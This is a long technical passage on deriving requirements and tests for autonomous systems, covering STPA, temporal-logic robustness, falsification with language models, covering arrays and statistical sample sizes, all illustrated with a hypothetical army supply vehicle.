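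The grasping arm's requirements include a rule that the position of the servicing spacecraft shall never equal the position of its target. The two could collide without breaking the rule as written, because their centres would still be apart. The rule needs to specify a minimum distance.

Mistakes of this sort have destroyed aircraft. Thomas (2017), in *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, describes an Airbus A320 whose software blocked the thrust reversers, which help slow a plane on the runway, until it detected that the plane had landed. Its criteria for landing were a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing gear strut and a wheel speed of at least 72 knots. During one unusual landing, the software blocked the reversers for nine seconds after touchdown, and the pilots could not override it. The aircraft ran off the runway and caught fire. The software would have passed a test against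 its specification, because the fault was in the specification.

### Deriving requirements from unsafe commands

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding overlooked requirements. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every part works as intended. The Department of Defense describes four steps, which a team could apply to the supply vehicle as follows.

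1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The losses might be an injured person or a late delivery. One hazard is that the vehicle moves while a person is dangerously close.
2. *Draw the control structure.* The operator sends commands to the vehicle's software, which controls the brakes and steering. Video and status reports travel back. The drawing should include all four vehicles, because they share one operator.
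3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* The team takes each command and asks how it could cause a hazard.
4. *Find the causes.* The team works out why each unsafe action might happen, and what would prevent it.

In the third step, the analysts consider four possibilities for each command: that somebody fails to give it, that giving it is itself dangerous, that it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order, and that it lasts too long or ends too soon. Take the operator's steering at roadworks:

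- Nobody steers after the vehicle calls, and the supplies wait at the roadside.
- The operator takes the controls on a clear road and overrides the vehicle's braking for a pedestrian whom the operator has not noticed.
- The operator starts steering before the video picture appears.
- The operator stops steering halfway past the road crew because another vehicle has called.

The last case is dangerous if the first vehicle keeps rolling. In the fourth step, the team might find that the software holds the last command because its designers expected only brief gaps in the radio signal. The team could then write the requirement that the vehicle shall start braking if no command arrives for 0.5 s while the operator is in control. Listing component failures would probably not have led to this requirement, since the radio, the software and the operator's console all work.

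Someone has to work out the 0.5 s limit from speeds and distances, because STPA does not supply it. In an aircraft example from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, the analysts derived the constraint that the decision to abort a landing must come within "TBD seconds". If the operator steers the system past the crew at 2 m/s, it travels 1 m in each half-second without a command.

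The department's evidence for the method comes from a flight test. *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) reports that a neural network flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft, in July 2023. The network's developers had trained it by trial and error, using deep reinforcement learning. Control could pass between a human, a conventional autopilot and the network during a flight, according to *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper*, MIT AeroAstro's notice about the original 2023 paper's prize.

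A team of experts carried out the STPA after the aircraft's mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the flight test. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The network could command potentially hazardous movements about several axes at once, and the protection meant to keep the aircraft within its flight limits was inadequate. Some procedures for passing control between human and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning the aircraft safely to human control might not have been safe.

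These findings show that the mandatory reviews had missed many issues, but not how many of the 50 would have caused an accident or whether a second team would have found the same ones. The department acknowledges that results vary widely with the analysts' skill, and that STPA does not itself estimate how probable or severe a risk is. STPA is therefore better for discovering requirements than for deciding which ones to test most.

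### Contradictions and impossible requirements

Analysts who add requirements one hazard at a time can easily introduce contradictions. FRET can search for them with a *realisability check*, which tests whether any system could meet all the requirements.

Chakraborty and colleagues found a conflict of this kind in the dressing study. One requirement was that the robot must immediately confirm any ambiguous or risky command. Another was that it must use a further channel of communication, such as gesture, before confirming an incomplete spoken command. The robot cannot meet both requirements when a spoken command is ambiguous and incomplete. A person reading 117 requirements could easily miss this conflict, because each is reasonable alone.

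The check also found that many requirements could fail at the first moment because nobody had stated the robot's starting condition. But the study checked each category of requirements separately, so it would have missed a safety requirement that contradicted a communication requirement. Some checks ran out of time, and the software did not account for probabilities. The team proposed a correction for the conflict the check had found and ran the check again, but did not report the result.

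Requirements for different components can also be incompatible. Tate and colleagues recommend listing the quality of information that each component needs and the quality that it produces. In their truck, the detector must find other cars at 200 m. The tracking software needs them detected at 150 m and the software that identifies crossing traffic needs them detected at 190 m, so the detector meets both needs. If the army bought a cheaper detector with a range of 170 m, the list would show that this is enough for the tracking software but not for the crossing-traffic software.

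A requirement can be impossible to meet even if it contradicts no other. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a warehouse robot that must never hit a wall. When engineers used a program to construct a controller for it, the program reported that none could exist. The specification didn't include the assumption that walls stay still, so the program allowed for walls that move and hit the robot. Adding that assumption solved the problem.

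The supply vehicle has a more realistic version of the same problem. It needs 1 s to react and 2 s to brake from 10 m/s, so it travels 20 m before it stops. A worker who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s covers 4.5 m in those 3 s, which leaves a gap of only 0.5 m from the required 25 m. The army would do better to assume that people in the road walk at up to 1.5 m/s than that they stand still, and to change the 25 m in the requirement to 30 m, which leaves a gap of 5.5 m.

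Staffing can create an impossible requirement too. Suppose the army requires the operator to start steering within 30 s of every call, and guiding one vehicle past the roadworks takes a minute. If a second vehicle calls 10 s after the operator has started on the first, it has to wait 50 s. The army has to relax the limit, add an operator or keep the vehicles far enough apart, because no improvement to the vehicles will fix this.

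### Behaviour that nobody can specify in advance

This approach works for stopping distances but may not work for driving as a whole. Abeywickrama and colleagues, who wrote their paper after a 2021 workshop of British researchers, take this problem seriously. Rule 163 of the UK's Highway Code tells a driver who has overtaken to return to the left promptly, but not to "cut in". Learner drivers spend much of their training on special cases of such rules. An engineer could specify a gap of 20 m instead, but that would be too long in slow traffic and too short on a motorway. Another rule tells drivers not to make somebody else slow down when they pull out, so whether they comply depends on what the other driver does.

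One response is to narrow the operational design domain until the behaviour becomes manageable. According to Abeywickrama and colleagues, most driverless systems that are candidates for deployment depend on this. It suits a supply vehicle that runs between two depots, but a vehicle restricted to empty roads is of little use, even though it is easy to specify. The Department of Defense also warns that even restricted conditions may not make adequate requirements possible.

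Engineers can also leave a specification incomplete and mark the gaps. In a *partial model*, they label which parts are complete, so that an analysis can return "unknown" where it might otherwise give a false pass or a false alarm. Filling every gap can take a lot of work. When engineers checked the specification of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs to patients, a missing detail caused a false alarm, and they needed a much more complex specification to remove it.

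An onboard monitor can also keep checking for violations after delivery, while the system works. This helps with situations that nobody staged in a test, but it still needs requirements, since a monitor can check only the rules it is given. Those rules will also change over a system's life. Abeywickrama and colleagues want tools that compare the meaning of the old and new versions, because a small edit can have large effects. For example, if an edit changes 25 m to 30 m, a vehicle that used to fail with a person at 27 m would no longer violate the requirement.

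The paper presents these replies as directions for research and does not test them. The objection is right that nobody can describe every correct action in advance, but a requirement can limit an outcome without listing its causes. The rule about the 5 m gap applies to a road worker, a fallen cyclist and a man on stilts, even if the engineers did not foresee the last case.

Limits of this kind are less helpful where two goals compete. Abeywickrama and colleagues describe a driverless vehicle in a market square where people wander across its path. The safest choice is to wait until the way is clear, but a vehicle that creeps forward is more likely to get through. If the supply vehicle had to keep a 5 m gap, it might have to wait until the market closes. At 1 m/s it could stop within about 1.1 m, so a smaller gap would be physically possible. The army and the people responsible for the square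 have to decide how close the vehicle may come to people before testers can check it against that limit.

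## Deriving test cases and pass criteria from a requirement

The supply vehicle must detect roadworks at least 50 m before the first cone and call the operator within 2 s of detecting them. Testers beside the road cannot see when the vehicle detects the roadworks, so they need a requirement they can check from outside: "While the vehicle is driving itself at up to 10 m/s, whenever the first cone of a closed lane is 50 m away or less, it shall call the operator within 2 s." Any run that satisfies both original requirements also satisfies this one.

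The sentence has a trigger (the cones), two limits (50 m and 10 m/s) and a deadline (2 s). Each needs its own tests, because programmers often make mistakes at limits, such as writing "less than" when they meant "at most".

| What the test varies | What the testers stage | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger present | Cones close the lane | A call within 2 s of the 50 m mark |
| Trigger absent | The same road without cones | No call |
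| Trigger almost present | One stray cone on the verge | No call |
| Distance limit | The vehicle sets off from 51, 50 and 49 m | A call within 2 s of the 50 m mark, or of setting off if it is already past it |
| Speed limit | Approaches at 9.5, 10 and 10.5 m/s | A call in time at 9.5 and 10 m/s |
| Deadline | Recordings with calls after 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 s | The scoring program passes two and fails the last |

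The start at 49 m would expose software that reacts only to crossing the 50 m mark. The approach at 10.5 m/s is outside the requirement, so a late call there is not a failure, but the army can use the result to see how quickly performance declines. A needless call on a clear road does not violate the requirement either. Needless calls matter when one operator handles four vehicles, so the army has to write a separate limit on them.

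Testers need to treat the deadline differently because they cannot choose when the vehicle calls. They can check that the scoring program distinguishes a call at 2.0 s from one at 2.1 s, and they can create conditions that delay the call, such as a weak radio signal.

The pass criterion also has to allow for measurement error. If the clocks can be wrong by 0.1 s, a measured delay of 1.95 s might really be 2.05 s. A team that accepts only measured delays of up to 1.9 s will reject some good runs but will never accept a late call.

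### Passes in which nothing was tested

The calling requirement applies only if there are roadworks. A vehicle that spends all day on clear roads therefore satisfies it even with its radio unplugged, which logicians call a *vacuous* pass.

Ilan Beer and colleagues reported in 2001 that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously when engineers first checked a new hardware design. Commercial *model checkers*, programs that compare a design with a formal specification, now look for vacuous passes as a standard step. But *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that no equivalent exists for the hand-written checks developers use on software agents.

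*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) describes a check for recorded runs. The tester writes a second formula stating that the trigger never occurs, which here means that the first cone is always more than 50 m away. A run that satisfies this formula does not test the calling requirement. A test report should therefore state that the vehicle met roadworks in 12 of 40 runs and called in time in all 12, because reporting 40 passes out of 40 would be true but misleading.

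### Writing the requirements in signal temporal logic

To score thousands of runs by computer, testers need a notation that a program can evaluate. FRET translates restricted English into temporal logic. Many test tools use a type of temporal logic called *signal temporal logic* (STL), which Oded Maler and Dejan Ničković introduced in 2004. STL describes signals, which are quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance.

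The simplest STL formula is an inequality, such as `gap >= 5`, where `gap` is the distance in metres from the bumper to the person ahead. Writers combine inequalities with "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and use three operators to specify when conditions must hold. `always[0,20]` means at every moment from 0 to 20 s, `eventually[0,20]` means at some moment in that time, and `until` means that one condition holds until another becomes true.

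Suppose a dummy comes into view at time 0. The stopping requirement then has two parts:

`always[0,20] (gap >= 5)`

`eventually[0,20] (speed <= 0.1)`

The second part allows for a speed sensor that never reads exactly zero. The calling requirement, for a run of five minutes, is:

`always[0,300] (cone_distance <= 50 implies eventually[0,2] (call >= 0.5))`

Here `call` is 0 before the vehicle calls and 1 afterwards.

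### The robustness value

Under a pass/fail criterion, a vehicle that stops 5.01 m from a person gets the same result as one that stops 15 m away. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, defined a number that distinguishes them. Informally, it is the largest disturbance a signal can tolerate before the verdict changes. In their example, a signal that drops below −10 must rise above 10 within two time units. Two signals satisfy this rule, but one barely gets above 10, and a little random noise makes it fail.

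A program computes a *robustness value* from the formula by a few rules:

- For `gap >= 5`, the value at each moment is `gap` minus 5.
- "Always" takes the lowest value in its period, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "And" takes the lower of two values, and "or" takes the higher.
- "Not" reverses the sign. "A implies B" means "not A, or B", so it takes the higher of B's value and A's value with the sign reversed.

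The run satisfied the requirement if the result is positive and violated it if the result is negative. Fainekos and Pappas proved that this calculation never overstates the margin. If a run scores 0.4 m, any run whose signals stay within 0.4 m of it also passes. A score of 0.2 m is therefore not a safe pass if the position sensor can be wrong by 0.3 m.

Suppose the supply vehicle is heavily loaded and brakes at only 2.5 m/s², half the rate assumed earlier, but reacts in 0.5 s. It is driving at 10 m/s when it detects a stationary dummy 30 m ahead. It travels 5 m before the brakes act and 10² / (2 × 2.5) = 20 m while braking, so it stops exactly 5 m short. On a wet road, where it brakes at 2.0 m/s², the braking distance increases to 25 m and the vehicle stops touching the dummy.

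| Road and speed | Before braking | While braking | Final gap | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 10 m/s | 5 m | 20 m | 5 m | 0 m |
| Wet, 10 m/s | 5 m | 25 m | 0 m | −5 m |
| Wet, 9 m/s | 4.5 m | 20.25 m | 5.25 m | +0.25 m |

The dry run meets "at least 5 m" with no margin. The wet run does not violate the army's requirement, which covers only dry roads, but it shows that the army cannot extend the requirement to wet roads unless the vehicle slows to about 9 m/s.

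These values cover only the gap part of the requirement. The speed part can never score more than 0.1, so if the tester joins the two parts with "and", a vehicle that stops 6 m short gets the same score as one that stops 12 m short. Developers of testing tools call this the *scale problem*. The simplest fix is to score the two parts separately.

The calling requirement has a worse problem, because the value measures how far signals are from their limits, not how close an event came to its deadline. A call after 0.1 s and a call after 1.9 s both score 0.5, while a call after 3 s scores −0.5, the same as no call. To measure timing, testers can record the delay as a separate signal and require `delay <= 2`, so that a call after 1.9 s scores 0.1.

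Vacuous passes can even get the highest robustness values. If the vehicle never comes within 80 m of a cone, the calling formula gives the run a value of at least 30, compared with 0.5 for a run in which the vehicle met roadworks and called correctly. Testers who rank runs by robustness value should first remove the vacuous passes.

### Searching for the worst run

Once each run has a number, a computer can search for the run with the lowest one. Engineers call this *falsification*. For the supply vehicle, it might work like this:

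1. The testers choose what may vary and how far, such as the vehicle's speed (5 to 10 m/s), its load, the grip of the road and the distance at which a person appears (30 to 60 m).
2. The program picks a value for each and simulates the run.
3. It computes the robustness value.
4. If the value is negative, the program saves the run as a counterexample and stops.
5. Otherwise it picks new values, usually close to those of the lowest-scoring run so far, but occasionally far away in case the worst run lies elsewhere.
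6. It repeats steps 2 to 5 until it finds a violation or reaches its limit on simulations.

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, illustrate the search with a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 s. With full throttle for roughly the first 17 s and less after that, the car reaches 119.6, which gives a value of about 0.4. With full throttle throughout, it reaches 120.2, which gives a value of about −0.2 and is therefore a counterexample. The search can use the 0.4 from the first attempt to choose similar inputs to try next, whereas a result of "pass" would not show that the car had come close to the limit.

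The ranges in step 1 need as much care as the requirement. If they allow a person to sprint at the vehicle from 3 m away, the program will quickly find a collision that no vehicle could avoid.

### Tests for a car that sees with a neural network

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) applies this approach to a simulated car that uses a neural network to recognise objects in camera images. Its five STL requirements include one that prohibits collisions, one that requires the sensors to detect a visible object within a set time, and one that prohibits a collision shortly after the sensors have missed or misplaced a visible object.

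In one scenario, a pedestrian walked out in front of a parked car. The team varied the speeds, the model and colour of the parked car, and the colours of the pedestrian's clothes. Unexpected combinations of these details can affect what the network detects. In one set of images, changing the car and the pedestrian's trousers from blue to white made the network miss the car. With a different model of car, also white, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian.

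The team chose 195 initial simulations so that every combination of two settings appeared at least once, as did every combination of three for the most important factors. The car collided in 67 of them. The team then searched from the nearest misses, using up to 300 more simulations, and found five more collisions. For the requirement linking collisions to sensor faults, there were 67 failures in the initial simulations and 12 more in the search. Failures were common in this scenario, and the systematic combinations exposed most of them.

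Some of the 67 collisions may reveal little about the software. The car approached at up to 30 m/s and was 1.4 s from the pedestrian when the pedestrian was directly ahead. At 30 m/s, that is a distance of 42 m, but the car would need 56 m to stop even if it immediately braked hard, at 8 m/s². Tuncali and colleagues recognised this general problem, and in a scenario with a car running a red light, they searched only for collisions that followed a sensor fault. They found one in 58 simulations. They used a simplified control system written for the study, so the failure counts do not apply to any car on the road.

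### Results from the 2026 falsification competition

Developers of falsification tools compare them each year in the ARCH-COMP competition. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives results for eight tools and random search. Each tool had ten attempts at each requirement, usually with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt, and the organisers independently checked many of the counterexamples. They declared no winner because each tool did well on some problems and badly on others.

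One newcomer, GLLMPro, asks OpenAI's GPT-5 to propose the test inputs. Its results for the simulated car, with inputs that change only in steps, show how much depends on the requirement:

| Requirement | Random search | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|
| Speed stays below 120 for 20 s | Never violated | Violated in all 10 attempts, at the first simulation |
| Engine speed stays below 4,750 rpm for 10 s | All 10, after 18.8 simulations on average | All 10, at the first simulation |
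| After changing into first gear, the car stays in it for 2.5 s | All 10, after 20.5 | All 10, after 36.4 |
| The same for fourth gear | All 10, after 47.9 | All 10, after 161 |

Random search fails to violate the speed limit because doing so requires nearly full throttle for the whole period. A language model can guess this from the word "throttle". Finding a violation is still not trivial, since another tool, ATheNA, found none in ten attempts despite a hand-written hint to keep the throttle high.

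Failing to find a violation is weak evidence that a system meets its requirement. In a 2026 competition, no tool found a case where the controller of a simulated steam condenser violated its requirement. But FReaK, which did not enter that year, had found one in each of its ten attempts in 2025, after an average of 45 simulations.

### Language models as test writers

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built a similar tool around GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. They gave it the formula, the names of the inputs and outputs, and the results of its last ten tests, including when each came closest to a violation. The model proposed one test at a time, up to 100 per attempt. The tool ranked first or joint first on 14 of 21 requirements against the 2025 competition entries. For six of them, the first simulation in every attempt violated the requirement.

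The models' success seems to come more from everyday knowledge of how cars work than from skill at searching. When the researchers gave a still smaller model only numbered inputs and a score, it needed an average of 25 simulations to break the speed limit and failed in one attempt out of ten. When they added the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed an average of 1.4 simulations and never failed.

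Their errors fit this explanation. GPT-5 mini never made the car break the rules for first and fourth gear when it could choose smoothly changing inputs, although FReaK broke both in every attempt. A gear is either engaged or not, so the robustness value stays the same however close the car comes to changing gear, just as the supply vehicle's score stays at 0.5 whether it calls early or late. The model also failed on the steam condenser, where the names offer few clues. For the supply vehicle, a language model would probably quickly suggest testing a loaded vehicle on a wet road, but be less useful for finding a timing fault in the radio software.

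Neither experiment shows how many of a model's proposals are valid, because GLLMPro discards proposals that are malformed, repeated or outside the permitted ranges and leaves them out of its simulation counts. The counts also exclude the model's own computation. GPT-5 mini's tool took about 82 s per test on the car problems, which is worthwhile if a simulation takes an hour but not if it takes a second.

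In both experiments, people wrote the requirements, and an ordinary program decided whether each test had exposed a violation. A bad suggestion from the model therefore wasted a simulation but could not produce a false pass. A team that also lets a model write the pass criteria loses that protection, because misreading the requirement could then cause the same error in both the test and its verdict.

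### When nobody can write down the right answer

All these methods need a formula that separates good behaviour from bad. Such a formula can be hard to write for the international rules for preventing collisions at sea (COLREG). Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues (2025), in *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems*, note that the rules deliberately use flexible terms, such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship", so that they fit many situations. A human officer interprets these terms on the spot, but whoever writes an automated test must decide in advance what they mean.

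Several research groups have tried to supply one. Some have translated the rules into temporal logic, and another devised a system of scores and penalties for encounters with a single ship. Vasanthan and colleagues at DNV, a company that certifies ships, think the conversion is still difficult.

As with the Highway Code's rule against cutting in, any fixed number will be wrong in some situations. If a tester decides that "ample time" means turning at least 6 minutes before the ships would meet, the robustness value will be the exact number of minutes by which a ship missed the limit. That precision will make it harder to see that the tester chose the limit rather arbitrarily.

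*Metamorphic testing* compares related runs, so the tester does not need to know the correct answer for each one. For example, a tester might simulate a ship approaching from the right on a calm, open sea, then rotate the whole encounter by 90 degrees. The autonomous ship should make the same turn relative to the other vessel. If the tester adds fog, the autonomous ship should not start turning later than it did in clear weather. A failure to meet either expectation suggests a fault, even if nobody can say exactly when the ship should have turned.

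But a ship that never turns would pass both comparisons, because it is wrong in the same way each time. The tester can also choose a false comparison, such as expecting a mirrored encounter to produce a mirrored response. Under COLREG, the ship that has the other on its right must normally give way, so mirroring the encounter changes which ship has to act.

Test results are also harder to interpret when software learns in service. *Concepts in Testing of Autonomous Systems* (Song, Engström and Runeson, 2021), which draws on a review of 45 publications and consultation with practitioners, notes that the same input can give different results once a system has adapted. If the ship turns later in fog, the cause may be what the software has learned since the original run rather than the fog. Testers can guard against this by freezing the software and repeating the original run before comparing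 other runs with it.

Another option is to ask experts. Vasanthan and colleagues expect computers to generate and score most encounters, while human testers examine samples, surprising results and situations that resemble past accidents. The testers know customs and expectations that are not written in any rule.

Experts can judge only a small share of the runs, because reviewing 10,000 runs at 5 minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Experts may also disagree, or judge a manoeuvre leniently because they know it ended well. A test team can measure the disagreement by having two navigators separately score the same 100 encounters, with each recording cut off before the outcome. If they agree on only 60, expert approval is too unreliable as a pass criterion for that kind of encounter. Vasanthan and colleagues base their case for expert testers on professional experience and report no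 such measurements.

Pass criteria can also come from human performance. Shipping has an *equivalence principle*, which requires an unconventional design to be at least as safe as a conventional one. This lets a regulator approve an autonomous ship without defining "ample time", as long as the ship handles encounters at least as well as human crews do. The Department of Defense recommends a similar approach for military systems and suggests *task-based certification*, in which a system qualifies for one task at a time, as a trainee does. For example, a ship might qualify for open water years before a busy harbour.

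It is difficult to establish how well people perform. Vasanthan and colleagues point out that human behaviour is hard to measure, and the department acknowledges that a relevant standard for human operators may not exist. Even with data, testers have to decide which humans to compare the vehicle with. Suppose 20 army drivers take the supply vehicle's stopping test and leave a median gap of 7 m, but the worst leaves only 2 m. A vehicle that always stops 4 m short does worse than the typical driver but better than the worst. The drivers also know they are being tested, so they probably brake earlier than they normally would.

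Matching human performance on average can also hide new kinds of failure. An autonomous ship might have fewer collisions than human crews overall, yet turn in ways that confuse the crews of nearby ships. Vasanthan and colleagues warn that it is unclear how such differences would affect overall risk. A regulator who uses human performance as the standard therefore still needs some absolute limits, such as a minimum passing distance, for mistakes that no competent crew would make.

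## Deciding how much testing is enough and when to test again

A test team has to decide which conditions to cover, such as low sun or a weak radio signal, and how many trials to run before a string of successes is strong evidence of reliability. Covering many conditions is not enough if each is tested only once. In sixty runs under sixty different conditions, a vehicle that fails half the time in one condition could easily pass its single run there.

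### Choosing the conditions

Take the requirement that the supply vehicle call its operator within 2 s once the first cone of a closed lane is 50 m away. Suppose the team lists six factors that might affect the call:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | Overcast, midday sun, low sun |
| Speed | 5, 7.5 or 10 m/s |
| Load | Empty, half, full |
| Vehicle ahead | None, car, truck |
| Radio signal | Strong, weak, intermittent |
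| Cone layout | Straight row, diagonal row, wide gaps, one cone on its side |

Five factors with three values each and one with four give 3⁵ × 4 = 972 combinations. At 20 minutes per run, testing every combination once would take 324 hours on the track.

Many faults depend on only one or two factors. If the vehicle fails to detect a fallen cone in low sun, any run with both conditions can expose the fault, whatever the load or speed. The six factors have 150 such pairs of values, and each run includes 15 of them.

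A *covering array* is a set of tests that includes every combination of values for any two factors, or for any three or more in a stronger array. An array for pairs needs at least 12 tests here, because cone layout and light alone have 4 × 3 = 12 combinations and each run can include only one of them. An array for triples needs at least 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. Programs that generate these arrays usually produce a few more tests than the minimum, because the same runs must cover the combinations for every group of factors.

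The first four factors in the table have 81 combinations, but nine runs cover every pair:

| Run | Light | Speed | Load | Vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Overcast | 5 m/s | Empty | None |
| 2 | Overcast | 7.5 m/s | Half | Car |
| 3 | Overcast | 10 m/s | Full | Truck |
| 4 | Midday sun | 5 m/s | Half | Truck |
| 5 | Midday sun | 7.5 m/s | Full | None |
| 6 | Midday sun | 10 m/s | Empty | Car |
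| 7 | Low sun | 5 m/s | Full | Car |
| 8 | Low sun | 7.5 m/s | Empty | Truck |
| 9 | Low sun | 10 m/s | Half | None |

A full load, for example, appears once with each speed, each kind of light and each vehicle ahead. But no run combines low sun, 10 m/s and a truck. If the vehicle calls late only when it is travelling at 10 m/s with a truck hiding the cones and low sun dazzling the camera, all nine runs will miss the fault.

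How much this matters depends on how many factors combine in real faults. Richard Kuhn, Dolores Wallace and Albert Gallo studied this in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), using fault records from several kinds of software. Kuhn and Wallace worked at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

| Software | Faults needing at most two factors | Faults needing at most three |
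|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 97% | 99% |
| NASA database | 93% | 98% |
| Web browser | 76% | 95% |
| Web server | 70% | 89% |

No fault in these records needed more than six factors to trigger it. The records are good evidence for covering triples of factors in ordinary software, and they show that covering only pairs can miss almost a third of the faults.

The six-factor limit may not apply to a neural network. Programmers write decisions as conditions, such as "if the signal is weak and the queue is full", and few of those conditions involve more than a handful of factors. A neural network combines thousands of pixel values in every decision, so nothing limits its faults to six factors. The simulated car lost sight of a pedestrian after the colour and model of a parked car changed, and many testers would not have listed those details as factors.

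The array can also miss failures that occur between the chosen values of a continuous condition. It tests speeds of 5, 7.5 and 10 m/s, but the camera mount might vibrate badly only at about 8.7 m/s. The team can add values near suspected limits or use falsification to search between the chosen ones. It should still report coverage of the listed values, not of all speeds up to 10 m/s.

Teams can also use covering arrays to measure data they already have. In its manual for operational testing, the Department of Defense suggests comparing the interactions between features in a test dataset with those in the environment where the system will operate. For example, if a month of driving records contains 105 of the supply vehicle's 150 pairs, its pair coverage is 70%, and the team can stage runs for the missing 45. The department also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training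 data, because a network may do well on familiar images but poorly on new ones.

### Counting the trials

Suppose the vehicle calls late in 5% of its encounters with roadworks. Its chance of calling in time is 0.95 in one run and 0.95ⁿ in all of *n* independent runs. For 59 runs, that is 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485, so it would pass all 59 less than 5% of the time, and a worse vehicle would pass them all even less often. If the vehicle passes all 59 runs, the team can therefore state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 5%.

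For any failure rate *p*, the team needs the smallest *n* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ is at most 0.05. When *p* is small, *n* is roughly 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Successes needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The 95% means that, over many uses, the method would rarely approve a vehicle with a failure rate of 5% or more, not that this vehicle has a 95% chance of being good enough.

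The rule also rejects many good vehicles. One that fails in only 1% of encounters has a 55% chance of passing, which requires completing 59 runs without a failure. If the team plans 93 runs and allows one failure, this vehicle's chance of passing rises to 76%, and the team can still rule out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence.

The team has to set the number of runs and permitted failures before it starts testing. If it restarts the count after every unsuccessful batch without changing anything, a vehicle with a 5% failure rate has about a 39% chance of completing at least one of ten 59-run batches without a failure.

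Covering arrays are poor evidence about failure rates. Thirty-six successes, one for each test in the smallest conceivable triple array, would rule out only failure rates above about 8%. Even that assumes combinations of conditions occur as often in service as in the array, which gives rare combinations as much weight as common ones. Running all 972 combinations 59 times each would take 57,348 runs. It is more practical to use an array to look for faults, then estimate the failure rate from a separate random sample of the conditions expected in service.

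### The 275 million miles

The RAND Corporation's Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same calculation to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The death rate from American road crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had no higher a death rate, a fleet would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

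Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Studying more frequent events requires fewer miles. Reported injuries occurred at 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars were no worse. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before deployment and that developers and regulators also needed other methods.

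The supply vehicles have a similar problem on a smaller scale. If the army wants to rule out an injury rate above one per million kilometres, it needs about 3 million kilometres of driving without an injury. Four vehicles driving at 36 km/h around the clock would take almost two and a half years to cover that distance.

### Runs that count for less than they seem

The calculation assumes that each trial is independent. If the team makes ten runs a day for six days, and each day's runs are on the same road in the same weather, the results may be closer to six independent trials than to 60. Six successes rule out only failure rates above about 39%. Repeating an identical simulation of deterministic software adds no evidence because it produces the same result each time. Tests with human operators need separate sample sizes because people differ and learn from one run to the next.

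The test conditions must also represent those in service. Suppose a fifth of a vehicle's encounters with roadworks happen in low sun, and it misses half of those roadworks but none in other light. Its overall failure rate is 10%, but it could pass 59 test runs, or even 5,900, if they all took place at noon.

Software changes also invalidate the calculation, because the old runs tested a different product. If the developers release an update every week and the team can make 20 live runs a week, no version will get 59 runs. The team could pool results across versions, but it would have to argue that the changes did not affect the behaviour in question.

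A *growth curve* is a more formal way to use older results. The team plots a measure such as wrong decisions per 100 runs for each version, fits a statistical model, and estimates when the system will be good enough. The Department of Defense recommends this in its guidebook but warns that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment. For example, if failures fall from 12 to 3 between May and September, the long summer days may explain part of the improvement.

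### Using simulation to choose the live tests

Simulation can supply far more runs than a track, but each simulated run is less accurate. According to the Department of Defense, methods that examine many circumstances can do so only because they make simplifying assumptions. Its guidebook describes a loop that uses cheap tests to choose the expensive ones:

1. The team starts with one component, such as the camera and the software that detects cones, and runs it through a large batch of simulated conditions.
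2. It sets aside the conditions in which the component almost always succeeds or fails, because another test there would reveal little.
3. It repeats some of the remaining conditions in more realistic tests.
4. If the results agree, it adds components or conditions and starts again.
5. If they disagree, it looks for the faulty model or assumption, corrects it and reruns the large batch.

Suppose the team simulates 100,000 approaches to a dummy. In 92,000 the vehicle meets the 5 m limit with more than 3 m to spare, and in 3,000 it fails badly. The team would choose most of its live tests from the other 5,000. It should also repeat a few of the 92,000 easy passes on the track, because the simulator may wrongly make a dangerous condition look easy, and the team would otherwise not test that condition live.

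Suppose the simulator predicts a final gap of 6.0 m, but the real vehicle repeatedly stops 4.6 m away. At 10 m/s, the vehicle covers the missing 1.4 m in 0.14 s. The team might find that the brakes take this long to respond and that the model omits this delay. After the correction, every simulated run at that speed that had passed with less than 1.4 m to spare becomes a failure, so a few live tests have changed how the team interprets thousands of simulated ones.

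The guidebook recommends comparing the spread of the simulated and real results as well as their means, because a simulator can match the average and still miss failures. Suppose the simulator and the vehicle both stop 6.0 m away on average, but the simulated gaps have a standard deviation of 0.1 m and the real ones 0.6 m. If the gaps are normally distributed, the simulator will predict virtually no failures, while the real vehicle would stop closer than the 5 m limit about once in 20 runs.

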